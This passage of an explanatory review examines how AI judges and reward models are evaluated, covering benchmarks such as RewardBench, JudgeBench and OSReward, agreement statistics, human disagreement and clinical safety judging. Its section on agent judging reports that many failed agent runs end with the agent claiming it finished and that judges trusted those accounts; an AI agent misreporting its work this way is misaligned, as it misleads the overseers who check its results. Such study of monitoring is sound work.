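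Many of the ordinary chat pairs were lopsided. In 28, one answer was rated 10 on MT-Bench and the other 1. Another 100 compared an answer from GPT-4-Turbo with one from Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model. Pairs with closer ratings (7–8 against 5–6) went into a separate section called Chat Hard. That section also included trick pairs in which, for example, the worse answer was well written but addressed a slightly different question.

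ArmoRM, the highest-ranked open model in the paper's results, scored 96.9% on Chat, 76.8% on Chat Hard, and 74.3% on test sets from the older preference datasets. Noisy labels explain some of the 23-point gap between Chat and the older sets, and the choice of pairs probably explains much of the rest. Lambert and colleagues published the section scores, but a developer who quoted only the Chat score would make the model look far more reliable than it was.

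An easy benchmark also becomes less useful as models improve. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse results when developers used them for training.

### Pairs built from a strong model's mistakes

For *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) looked for pairs of answers that were hard to judge but in which one was objectively correct. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming several times each. They kept a question only if GPT-4o got it right at least once and wrong at least once, then paired a right answer with a wrong one. In one pair, GPT-4o gave the capacity of a noisy communication channel as 0.79 bits in one answer and 0.5 bits, the correct value, in the other, with plausible derivations in the same style.

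This produced 350 pairs. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as an error. The 2023 MT-Bench figures that exclude ties leave such verdicts out. GPT-4o was right on 56.6% of pairs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 64.3%, compared with 79.5% for each on MT-Bench under the same scoring rule. The best judge, o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting, reached 80.9% on the new pairs.

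GPT-4o was further from guessing than Tan and colleagues suggest when they describe its result as only slightly better than random guessing, which they put at 50%. A judge that tossed a new coin for each order would be right both times on only 25% of pairs, and one that always chose the first answer would score zero. The two-order rule probably also helps explain why some specialised judges scored far below 50%, including one at 13.1%.

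*RM-Bench* (2024) also takes both responses from the same strong model, and varies their style to test whether reward models favour appearance over content.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor to RewardBench, gave reward models one correct response and three incorrect ones for most of its 1,865 prompts. About 70% of the prompts were previously unreleased questions from real users. Models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original RewardBench.

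Some of this drop comes from the new format. Suppose a model ranks the correct response above any single incorrect one 90% of the time. If its errors are independent, it will rank the correct response above all three incorrect ones only 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time, a fall of 17 points even if the pairs are no harder. Real errors tend to coincide, because a model that scores the correct response too low may rank several incorrect ones above it. The format therefore probably lowers scores by somewhat less than 17 points.

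Even a benchmark designed to be difficult can filter out difficult items. For the 475 factuality prompts in their benchmark, Malik and colleagues had two language models check each response for errors, and kept only the responses on which both models gave the same verdict. This avoids many wrong labels, but it also removes responses whose errors only one model noticed.

RewardBench 2 also has 102 prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". To do well on these, a model must score every correct answer above every incorrect one, without strongly preferring one correct answer to another. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) left out these prompts because they didn't suit its test, leaving 1,763 of the 1,865 cases. Omitting them can change which model looks better. In the published results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averages 75.4% across all six subsets and a reward model based on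 Llama 3.1 70B averages 76.1%. Without these prompts, the averages are 77.0% and 73.6%.

### The same 21 judges on three benchmarks

In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges from nine providers on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench. Their 118 runs produced about 541,000 judgments. RewardBench's standard setup for AI judges puts every correct response first, so a judge that always chose the first response would score 100%. They therefore randomised the order of the responses on that benchmark.

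The table shows six of the judges. The MT-Bench figures leave out votes that people called ties.

| Judge | Released | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 83.2% | 66.7% | 88.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 84.1% | 66.4% | 89.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78.8% | 69.6% | 90.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.6% | 81.2% | 94.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 84.8% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
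| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 84.9% | 96.4% | 95.6% |
| Range for all 21 | | 78.8–85.1% | 64.5–96.4% | 82.9–95.6% |

Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 4.6 are less than a point apart on MT-Bench, but on JudgeBench Llama is wrong on about one pair in three and Claude on fewer than one in twenty. A developer who chose between them by agreement with human votes would see no reason to pay for the stronger judge, even to check difficult mathematics.

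MT-Bench can't separate these judges because its labels record people's preferences, and people often disagree. In the original study, two people agreed on 81% of first-turn votes, excluding ties. Once a judge agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other, getting better at finding errors hardly raises its score. JudgeBench leaves judges more room to improve because each pair has one correct answer.

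The JudgeBench scores also depend on the testing method. GPT-4o scored 10 points higher in Norman and colleagues' test than in the original JudgeBench study, probably in large part because they measured agreement with the answers in a single order and didn't count verdicts that changed with the order as errors. They also switched off or limited step-by-step reasoning where they could, which may have lowered the scores of models such as GPT-5.4. The strongest models may have seen some of JudgeBench's public questions in training, which would raise their scores.

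In a separate test, Norman and colleagues showed judges each pair of answers in both orders. Llama reversed its verdict on 7.7% of MT-Bench pairs and 25.3% of JudgeBench pairs, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so on 3.8% and 2.2%, respectively. Dropping reversed verdicts would remove a quarter of Llama's JudgeBench pairs but only about 2% of Claude's, which would make the two judges look more alike.

Repeating a test with the responses in the same order doesn't reveal whether a judge favors one position. Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts when the researchers repeated the MT-Bench test (a reliability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect), but it chose the response in one of the two positions about 69% of the time. The 21 judges showed almost no preference for longer answers, a bias that had worried earlier researchers. The correlation between length and verdict was about 0.01 or less for every judge,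 though Norman and colleagues used only one set of judging instructions.

They recommend testing a judge on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one based on correctness. When judges were ranked by kappa, Llama fell from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th.

### A gap that chance does not explain

Norman and colleagues also found that raw agreement on MT-Bench was 34 to 41 points higher than Cohen's kappa for every judge. They attribute this to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because MT-Bench has three possible labels. But at that baseline, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 84.9% agreement would give:

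κ = (0.849 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.77

The reported kappa is 0.51. If chance agreement is one third, that corresponds to raw agreement of about 67%, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties included.

The likely explanation is that the kappa includes votes that people called ties. In their appendix, Norman and colleagues define raw agreement as excluding ties, but for kappa they say only that they used the standard formula and don't specify which votes went into it.

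If the inference is right, chance explains less than half of the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro's 84.9% agreement and its kappa of 0.51. Without ties there are two options, so the chance baseline is 50%, and correcting for it gives a kappa of 0.70. Including ties lowers kappa to 0.51. Despite three years of progress in AI, these values are close to GPT-4's first-turn figures on MT-Bench in 2023, which were 0.70 without ties and 0.49 with them.

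The JudgeBench figures have a smaller mismatch. Gemini 3.1 Pro has higher raw agreement than Claude Opus 4.6 (96.4% against 95.6%) but a lower kappa (0.84 against 0.88). If the two labels are equally common, these kappas correspond to about 92% and 94% agreement. JudgeBench has no tied reference labels, so the raw rate may also leave out cases in which the judge called a tie or gave no usable verdict. Llama's kappa of 0.28 corresponds to 64% agreement, so the large difference between the older and newer judges remains.

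A study can avoid this confusion by reporting agreement on the same set of pairs with and without ties. *FinTradeBench* (2026), a test of financial reasoning, reports that its judge agreed with a human reviewer on all 15 pairs where the reviewer had a preference, but on only 70.8% of pairs when ties were included.

### Questions the judge can answer itself

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested one reason an item might be hard for a judge, which is that the judge can't answer the question itself. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with worked solutions, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200, and three annotators marked each answer as correct, incorrect or "not sure". The researchers left out the 14% of answers on which the annotators reached no consensus or were mostly unsure.

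Five of the models then acted as judges, each choosing the correct answer from a pair. The researchers split the results by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself. The table gives Cohen's kappa with the human verdicts:

| Judge | Answered correctly, no solution provided | Answered incorrectly, no solution provided | Answered incorrectly, human solution provided |
|---|---|---|---|
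| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.63 |

A developer who tested GPT-4o as a judge only on questions it could answer would find good agreement with human judges. On questions it could not answer, GPT-4o was much less reliable unless it had a correct solution to compare with. Letting it write its own solution lowered kappa from 0.30 to 0.16 on the questions it had answered incorrectly.

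A model can write the solution, but someone needs to check it. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 solutions MT-Bench supplies for its mathematics and reasoning questions, all written by GPT-4, had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. On questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, its checked solutions helped judges nearly as much as human-written ones.

Solving a problem and judging answers to it seem to be related abilities, but a model can be much better at the first. In Tan and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o solved 55% of JudgeBench's questions and judged 57% of the pairs correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88% of the programming problems but judged only 64% of the programming pairs correctly. A judge may be able to write a working program without noticing a subtle bug in someone else's.

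### Judging what AI agents did

An AI agent carries out a task by using software, so its judge must decide whether a series of actions achieved the goal. Two benchmarks from 2026 report separate results for harder cases.

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,808 tasks in which an agent must call the right software tools in the right order. Each request has an easy, a medium and a hard version. The harder versions are worded more vaguely, but the correct sequence of calls stays the same. A program scored five agents' calls against that sequence, and the researchers measured how closely six AI judges matched the program's scores.

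When the judges did not see the correct sequence, their alignment with the program, averaged over the five agents, was 90–91% on easy requests and 78–80% on hard ones. The medium level is less informative, because the researchers' checks unanimously confirmed that the medium version was harder than the easy one for only 58% of tasks, compared with 94% for the step from medium to hard.

Verma and colleagues conclude that difficult tasks impose a ceiling that larger judges can't overcome. Part of this ceiling may have come from their instructions, which were to give full marks by default when judges didn't have the correct sequence. A judge that always gave full marks would match the program less well on hard requests simply because the agents made more mistakes there. When the researchers changed the default to half marks, alignment on hard requests rose by 4 to 6 points for the two weakest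 agents and by at most 1 point for the other three.

Showing judges the correct sequence didn't always help, in contrast to Krumdick and colleagues' results. It lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's average alignment by 3.9 points, apparently because Gemini followed the supplied sequence too rigidly.

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate websites, phones and desktop computers. Three people judged whether each of 1,019 runs had succeeded. When they disagreed, two senior reviewers examined the run together and settled the label, so the benchmark kept many disputed runs that other studies might have deleted. Most of the 284 runs in a subset called OSReward-Hard came from these disputes.

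They tested 27 judges. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, was right on 89.7% of all runs and 69.7% of the Hard runs, and the average judge fell to 52% on Hard. The most common error was to accept an unfinished task as a success. This became much worse on the Hard runs:

| Judge | Failed runs caught, all | Failed runs caught, Hard | Successful runs accepted, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.9% | 69.7% | 69.8% |
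| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.3% | 45.5% | 90.7% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 17.2% | 90.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 46.3% | 1.5% | 98.8% |

Many of the failed runs in Hard end with the agent saying it has finished. Judges relied heavily on the agent's account. Removing the agent's written reasoning and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts, while altering the screenshots changed only 5–7%. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of judges on Hard because 70% of the runs are failures, so a judge that rejected every run would score about 70%, as high as Claude Opus 4.8.

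### How hard-only tests mislead

If Sun and colleagues had left the Hard runs out of OSReward, the results would have shown almost no difference between Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-4o. Both judges were right on about 97% of the other 735 runs.

Reporting only the Hard runs would make both judges look less reliable than they are on ordinary work. Sun and colleagues designed the subset for diagnosis and deliberately included a higher proportion of failures than the full set has. JudgeBench has a similar bias because it excludes every question that GPT-4o always answered correctly, and many everyday requests are like those questions.

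If each judge's accuracy on Hard and other runs stayed the same, its overall accuracy would depend on the mix:

| Share of runs that are Hard | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 97% |
| 5% | 96% | 94% |
| 28%, as in OSReward | 90% | 81% |
| 60% | 81% | 62% |
| 100% | 70% | 39% |

The cheaper judge might be a reasonable choice for a company whose agents mostly do routine tasks, but a company that uses the judge only on disputed runs would need the stronger one, which would still be wrong on about three in ten of those runs.

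### Hard for which judge?

Tan and colleagues checked whether JudgeBench was unfair to GPT-4o as a judge because the wrong answers in it came from GPT-4o. They built 270 new pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's right and wrong answers. Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8% on its own, while GPT-4o's fell only from 56.6% to 53.9%, which made GPT-4o the more accurate judge on the new pairs.

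A benchmark labeled "hard" can therefore become easy as judges improve. JudgeBench was hard for nearly every model at its launch, but by early 2026 it was mostly easy for Claude Opus 4.6, though still hard for Llama 3.3 70B. A study that used it as the difficult part of a test would now overstate how well the newest judges handle difficult items. Conversely, if a developer replaces a strong judge with a cheaper one, items in an "easy" set that the first judge handled well may be too hard for the second.

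One remedy is to sort items again for each judge, for example by whether it can answer the question without help, as Krumdick and colleagues did. Another is to rerun Tan and colleagues' method with a current model, so that the wrong answers are mistakes strong models still make. The old pairs remain useful for measuring progress, since scores on a set that keeps changing can't be compared from year to year.

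Both remedies need questions with verifiable answers, so a benchmark rebuilt this way can stay hard but can't test how a judge handles requests with no single right answer.

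## Items on which the human judges disagree

Human judges tend to disagree when a request has no single right answer, when an item is hard, or when one of them is careless, and the votes alone don't show which of these is the cause. Researchers who need one reference label per item usually drop the disputed items, take a majority vote, or make a rater choose a single label. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) describes majority voting as the most common approach. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, point out that some recent datasets have only one human label per item, which hides disagreement completely.

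### One set of verdicts, four scores

Suppose three people and two AI judges label 100 chatbot replies as toxic or not toxic. The people agree on 70 replies. The other 30 contain friendly swearing, and the instructions don't specify whether that counts as toxic. All three think either label is defensible, but they have to choose one. On each of these replies, two choose "not toxic" and one chooses "toxic".

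Judge A matches the people on 66 of the 70 clear replies and calls 20 of the 30 disputed ones toxic. Judge B matches them on 62 of the 70 and calls all 30 disputed replies not toxic.

| Treatment of the 30 disputed replies | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 94% | 89% |
| Use the majority vote | 76% | 92% |
| Use one randomly picked person's choice | 79% | 82% |
| Accept either label | 96% | 92% |

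Judge A's score ranges from 76% to 96% depending on how the disputed replies are treated, even though its verdicts stay the same. The treatment also determines which judge scores higher. A moderator who wants to remove anything that might reasonably offend would prefer Judge A, which flags 20 of the disputed replies, to Judge B, which flags none. Scoring against the majority vote would lead that moderator to choose Judge B instead.

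### The case for leaving disputed items out

If all three people accept either label, a judge that picks one of them has not made a mistake. The reference label depends on how the raters happened to resolve a question that the instructions left open, so a mismatch with it isn't evidence against the judge. Bulla, Mongiovì and Gangemi similarly argue in *Underperformance or Pluralism* that scoring a model against an averaged "gold standard" may underestimate its performance on opinions and moral questions.

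Careless labels can also lower a good AI judge's measured agreement. Suppose that every item has one right answer out of two, that each person gives it 80% of the time, and that people's mistakes are random and independent. An AI judge that is right 95% of the time will match a single person on 77% of items and the majority of three people on 86%. On items where all three agree, it will match them 94% of the time, because only about 1.5% of unanimous labels are wrong. Here, dropping the disputed 48% of items gives the most accurate of these estimates of the judge's ability.

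Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, found that labels on disputed items are often unreliable. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, includes 100 new human labels for each of 3,113 items from SNLI and MNLI, two older tests in which people read a passage and decide whether a statement follows from it, contradicts it, or does neither. Only three of the original five raters had agreed on each of these items. The new majority label differed from the old label on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items.

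One passage describes a woman sitting on a bench with headphones on, and the statement is that she is listening to music. Three of the five original raters thought this followed, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose "neither". Models that chose "neither", the better answer, had been marked wrong.

### What the cleaned figure leaves out

These arguments justify reporting a separate figure for settled items. But that figure doesn't show how the AI judge handles disputed items. The judge will still be given them in practice, when there are no human votes to identify which items are disputed.

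A close vote among a few raters is also a poor guide to which items have no right answer. Another ChaosNLI item describes a person gliding with a huge parachute and pairs this with the statement that they are falling to safety. The original raters split three to two, as they had on the headphones item, but the 100 new raters split 50–50. A rule that drops three-to-two splits would remove both items, whereas collecting more labels would have preserved the headphones item, which has an answer that nearly everyone accepts.

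Better labels can also show that a model is weaker than it seemed. Nie and colleagues asked another 100 people to label 200 items from each source. On the MNLI items, this new panel's majority matched the old labels 66% of the time. RoBERTa, the best model tested, matched them 67% of the time across the full set, so it seemed as good as a large panel of people. Against the new labels, the panel scored 86% and the model 64%. Across the SNLI and MNLI items, models' accuracy fell from about 90% on the items where people agreed most to about 50% on those where they agreed least. These models came out in 2018 and 2019 and are far weaker than current AI judges.

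Elangovan and colleagues found a similar but smaller decline with a newer model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They ran it 20 times on each of about 10,000 MNLI items and compared its most common answer with the most common answer of five people:

| Human labels | Share of items | Judge matches the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 58% | 89% |
| Four agree | 25% | 78% |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 61% |
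| All items | 100% | 82% |

Keeping only the unanimous items would have raised the reported agreement from 82% to 89%. On SNLI, the same filter would have raised it from 76% to 80%. Agreement is lower on disputed items partly because their labels are unreliable, as in ChaosNLI, so the judge's true accuracy on these items may be higher than 61%.

A majority vote keeps every item but discards the labels of the people who were outvoted. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) measured how much this matters for systems that classify online comments and other social media content. They estimated how consistently people label the same item and used that estimate to separate each person's stable opinion from random error. They then compared the classifier's output with every stable opinion instead of the majority vote.

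Gordon and colleagues' correction lowered the ROC AUC of a toxic-comment classifier from 0.95 to 0.73. ROC AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Much of the fall may be unavoidable. If two people firmly believe that a comment is toxic and a third firmly believes that it isn't, any single verdict will contradict at least one of them. The lower score is therefore a better guide to how many people would object to the classifier's decisions than to how many errors a better classifier could fix.

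Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023) argue for keeping disagreement in the data more generally, an approach they call perspectivism.

### When a rater would accept either label

In the example of friendly swearing, each person thought both labels were defensible. Guerdan and colleagues call this rating indeterminacy. It occurs when an item lacks context or when the instructions don't fully define a property such as toxicity. Unlike ordinary disagreement, it can arise with a single rater.

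Forcing a rater who finds both labels reasonable to choose one loses information. Suppose that 50% of people would accept only "not toxic" for a certain reply, 20% would accept only "toxic", and 30% would accept both. If the last group chooses at random, 35% of votes will be for "toxic", although half of the people think that label is reasonable. The vote would look the same if 35% of people accepted only "toxic" and everyone else accepted only "not toxic". Guerdan and colleagues prove that a forced-choice task can reveal which labels people would accept only if it has a separate option for each combination of labels, such as "maybe" for cases where both are reasonable.

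Asking raters for a single label hides whether they would also have accepted another. This biases the test when people and AI judges choose differently between labels they both accept. For example, if people who would accept either label usually choose "not toxic" and the judge usually chooses "toxic", they will appear to disagree even though they would accept the same labels. Two raters with different standards can also appear to agree because they happen to choose the same label.

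Guerdan and colleagues tested eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. They asked each model for a single label and, separately, for every label that could reasonably apply. The models differed greatly in how they chose a single label when more than one could apply. When rating the fluency of summaries, for example, the chance that a model that chose the negative label would also accept the positive one ranged from about 10% to 53%, depending on the model.

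The researchers selected the best judge by each of several agreement measures, then tested how well it decided which outputs to block and estimated how common a property was. For toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh of eight judges when the measure used forced choices, but Mistral Small ranked first when the measure counted every label that people would accept. Claude's blocking decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's.

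To avoid this, Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters to mark every label they consider reasonable. For the reply described above, 50% of people would mark "toxic" and 80% would mark "not toxic". If the judge includes those labels in 60% and 70% of repeated runs, its squared error is:

(0.60 − 0.50)² + (0.70 − 0.80)² = 0.02

The average of this error over all items measures how closely the judge's sets of acceptable labels match people's, and lower is better. In the experiments, using this average to select judges produced better choices than using any measure based on forced choices. Researchers who already have forced choices don't need to collect all their ratings again. Collecting both forced choices and sets of acceptable labels for 100 items was enough to estimate how people choose when they find more than one label acceptable, and the resulting measure worked almost as well.

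However, the 30% figure depends on an assumption about which other labels people would have accepted. Guerdan and colleagues had to simulate these labels because the datasets contained only people's forced choices. They tried a range of values for the simulation, based on the AI judges' behaviour, and held each value constant across all items in a task. Their correction assumes the same simple relationship they used to simulate the data, which gives it an advantage it might not have with real raters. Marking several labels may also take people longer and cost more.

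Elangovan and colleagues propose another way to avoid relying on one correct label. They group items by the most common human rating and, within each group, compare the spread of people's ratings with the spread of the judge's. This preserves minority views, but a mismatch on a few individual items may not show up in the group's totals. Guerdan and colleagues add that the comparison is still unreliable when items have more than one reasonable label but each rater had to choose only one.

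### Are the disputed items also hard for the judge?

An AI judge can do worse on items where people agree than on items where they disagree. In one of Elangovan and colleagues' tests, Mistral Large rated the coherence of news summaries from 1 to 5. Its agreement with the median of three experts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.49 overall, 0.35 on summaries where all three experts agreed, and 0.55 on those with the most disagreement. Dropping the disputed summaries would therefore have lowered its score. The experts agreed most often on very high and very low ratings, while Mistral never gave a 1 and almost never gave a 5.

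Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, examined the question directly, using all 1,600 summaries from the same benchmark. Eight people and 17 AI judges had rated every summary on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, giving 6,400 combinations of summary and criterion.

A low rating doesn't mean that a summary was hard to rate, since everyone may easily see that it is bad. Two ratings may also differ only because one rater is stricter. Cong and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that predicts each rating from the summary's overall quality, the rater's strictness and the strictness of the criterion:

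log(chance of rating c + 1 / chance of rating c) = quality − rater's strictness − criterion's strictness − threshold for that step

Cong and colleagues fitted the model once to the people's ratings and once to the AI judges'. They then measured how far each actual rating was from the prediction and averaged these gaps for each summary and criterion. Suppose the model predicts ratings of 4.2, 3.6 and 3.0 from three raters, who actually give 4, 5 and 1. The gaps are 0.2, 1.4 and 2.0, and their average is 1.2. They call this average "residual hardness". A high value means the ratings varied in ways that quality and strictness don't explain.

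People and AI judges agreed moderately about which summaries were good, with a rank correlation of 0.371, where 1 would mean the same order. But their residual hardness scores had a rank correlation of only 0.089 across the 6,400 combinations. The weakest judges and the less expert people don't fully explain this low figure, because it was still only 0.092 with just the three expert raters and the seven largest AI judges, even though the correlation for quality rose to 0.688.

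To see what this means for filtering, divide the combinations into an easier and a harder half for people, and do the same for the AI judges. If the two kinds of difficulty were unrelated, 25% of combinations would be easier for people but harder for the judges. The actual share was 23.3%. A researcher who kept only the half that people found easier would therefore still have a set in which about 47% of the combinations were in the judges' harder half, compared with 50% before filtering. (Residual hardness isn't the same as disagreement, but among the human raters the two were closely related.)

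The mismatch was largest for consistency, meaning whether the source article supports the summary's claims. About 75% of the consistency ratings were in the harder half for the AI judges, compared with 51% for people. For coherence, the shares were 35% and 57%. A filter based on human disagreement would therefore tend to remove coherence ratings that the AI judges gave steadily and keep consistency ratings that they gave less steadily. Cong and colleagues suggest that checking facts against a source is especially hard for AI judges, while people may apply more varied standards to coherence.

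The study covers only one benchmark, and its largest judge had 14 billion parameters, so the pattern may differ for leading models. Residual hardness measures unpredictability rather than error. If all 17 judges overrated a summary in the same way, the model would estimate a higher quality for it, and the summary would appear easy.

*CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found more overlap between the answers that are hard for human judges and those that are hard for AI judges. It collected riddles from 62 communities, such as one asking for the name of "the German 9/11", and had 28 model configurations answer them. Two AI judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, decided whether the answers were correct. Two native speakers also judged each of 4,018 answers. The speakers disagreed with each other on 27% of the answers on which the AI judges disagreed, 8.4 times the rate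 for answers on which the AI judges agreed (so about 3%).

This may be because the AI judges and the speakers all had a reference answer for each riddle, so their task was narrower than judging how coherent a summary is. Even so, the two speakers agreed on 73% of the answers that divided the AI judges, and a filter that kept only the answers on which people agreed would keep all of these. Both studies therefore suggest that dropping disputed items leaves many of the cases that are difficult for an AI judge in the test.

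Disagreement between AI judges is an imperfect warning sign too, since the two judges shared about two-thirds of their errors. Each rejected 25–29% of the valid answers that differed from the reference answer. Nguyen and colleagues left an answer out of their accuracy figures if no rule or person had scored it and the judges didn't produce a shared verdict. This excluded 1.78% of responses, too few to change overall accuracy by more than 2 percentage points.

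### Why a judge can seem to agree with people better than they agree with each other

On the MNLI items that Elangovan and colleagues studied, Claude seemed to outperform people only where people disagreed. On the unanimous items, alpha was 1.00 among people and 0.83 between Claude and the human majority. On the most disputed items, the figures were 0.04 and 0.37. Across all the items they were 0.70 and 0.72, so a reader who saw only the overall figures might conclude that Claude was as reliable as a person.

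This is partly a result of the sorting. People agree perfectly on unanimous items by definition, and their agreement is bound to be low on items grouped together because they disagreed. The same effect can make a useless judge look good. Suppose that two people choose between two labels and agree on 40% of items. A judge that picks labels at random will match each person half the time, which is more often than they match each other. Elangovan and colleagues confirmed this with simulated labels, and found that the random judge's apparent advantage disappeared as the share of items on which people agreed increased.

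Comparing the AI judge with a panel's average gives it a further advantage. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) had 16 managers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate AI-written decisions for ten business scenarios, scoring each decision from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The rank correlation between two managers averaged 0.158, while the correlation between Claude and the managers' average was 0.715. Ozturk Birim and colleagues conclude that Claude follows the managers' collective opinion more consistently than one manager follows another.

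But an average is easier to match than a person, because individual quirks and errors partly cancel out. A fairer comparison is between one manager and the average of the other 15. If *r* is the typical correlation between two managers and *n* is the number of managers in the average, the expected correlation is:

r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)r) = 0.158 × √15 / √(1 + 14 × 0.158) ≈ 0.34

The formula assumes that all pairs of managers are equally correlated, and it is only approximate for rank correlations. Claude's 0.715 is still about twice this benchmark, but the published comparison makes it look four and a half times as high. Claude probably tracked the panel's shared opinion better than a typical manager, although the evidence is only 40 ratings of ten decisions.

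The managers' ratings may have correlated weakly with one another because they varied little, averaging 4.58 out of 5, rather than because the managers held conflicting views. Claude's ratings averaged 3.53 and were within one point of the managers' average in only 57.5% of cases. Claude would therefore be more useful for ranking decisions than for applying a fixed standard. If a company approved only decisions that scored at least 4, Claude would probably reject many that the managers would accept.

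An average can also hide real disagreement among the human judges, as it can with divided preferences in training data. An AI judge that gives a middling score can match a divided panel's average while agreeing with none of its members. The same problem arises when clinicians disagree about a diagnosis, and researchers can detect it only if they keep the individual ratings.

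## Judges of clinical answers and of unsafe AI behaviour

Hospitals and AI developers use AI judges to look for dangerous mistakes, such as a chatbot mishandling a conversation about suicide or an AI agent deceiving its user. When such mistakes are rare, a judge that misses most of them will still agree with human judges almost all the time. A validation study can reveal that the judge misses them only if it includes enough dangerous mistakes of the kinds that occur in use.

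Much of the clinical evidence concerns AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note for the patient's record. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) mentions one vendor whose system drafts notes for more than a million encounters a week, far more than clinicians could review. It also cites a review of 49 healthcare studies that used AI judges. Thirteen involved no human experts in validating the judge, and the others used a median of three.

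### How 90% agreement can hide every unsafe note

Abou Mrad and colleagues illustrate the problem with a constructed example. Clinicians and a judge each read 100 notes and decide whether each one keeps an instruction to seek emergency care. A note without the instruction is unsafe. In both versions of the example, the judge misses five unsafe notes and raises five false alarms, so it agrees with the clinicians on 90 notes. But 50 notes are unsafe in the first version and only five in the second, so the judge's sensitivity, the share of unsafe notes it catches, is 90% in the first and zero in the second.

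The last column below shows average counts for a third case, in which unsafe notes become rare but the first judge stays the same.

| | 50 unsafe notes | 5 unsafe notes, all missed | 5 unsafe notes, first judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe notes caught | 45 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Unsafe notes missed | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| False alarms | 5 | 5 | 9.5 |
| Agreement rate | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 0% | 90% |
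| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.43 |

Overall agreement is a weighted average, so unsafe notes barely affect it when they are rare:

agreement = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

Prevalence is the share of notes that are unsafe. If the first judge began missing every unsafe note, its agreement rate would fall by 45 percentage points at a prevalence of 50%, but by only 4.5 points at a prevalence of 5%. Kappa is low for a judge that misses every unsafe note, but it also falls from 0.80 to 0.43 for an unchanged judge when prevalence drops from 50% to 5%, so a low kappa alone doesn't show that a judge misses unsafe notes.

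Published error rates can hide misses in the same way if they are calculated over all cases. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* compared GPT-4o with clinicians in rating how chatbots handled users who might be at risk of suicide. In 4.5% of 1,350 pairs of ratings, GPT-4o gave one of the two milder grades when the clinician had chosen "high potential for harm". The study also reports sensitivity for several judges, which missed between 15% (GPT-5.2) and 23% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) of the 106 ratings on which the clinicians' consensus was "high potential for harm".

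*Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* reports a "critical miss rate" of 0.17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge. Out of 1,200 answers, accurate and inaccurate, the judge gave its top score to two that a panel of radiologists considered inaccurate. Those two would be 1% of the inaccurate answers if there were 200, but half of them if there were only four.

### Answers that physicians called unsafe and judges passed

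Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an evaluation of a paediatric decision-support system in which AI judges agreed with physicians when both rated answers on a graded safety scale. When told to give a pass or fail instead, the judges passed 89–100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe, a sensitivity of at most 11%.

These two results are compatible, because a judge can put answers in the right order and still set its pass mark too low. Suppose a judge scores every safe answer 5 and every unsafe answer 3. Its scores separate the two groups perfectly, but it will pass every unsafe answer if its pass mark is 3. If this happened, the judges considered the faults less serious than the physicians did, and the unsafe answers were neither ambiguous nor especially hard to recognise. The high pass rate could also mean that the judges overlooked the faults, and the percentages don't distinguish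 between these explanations.

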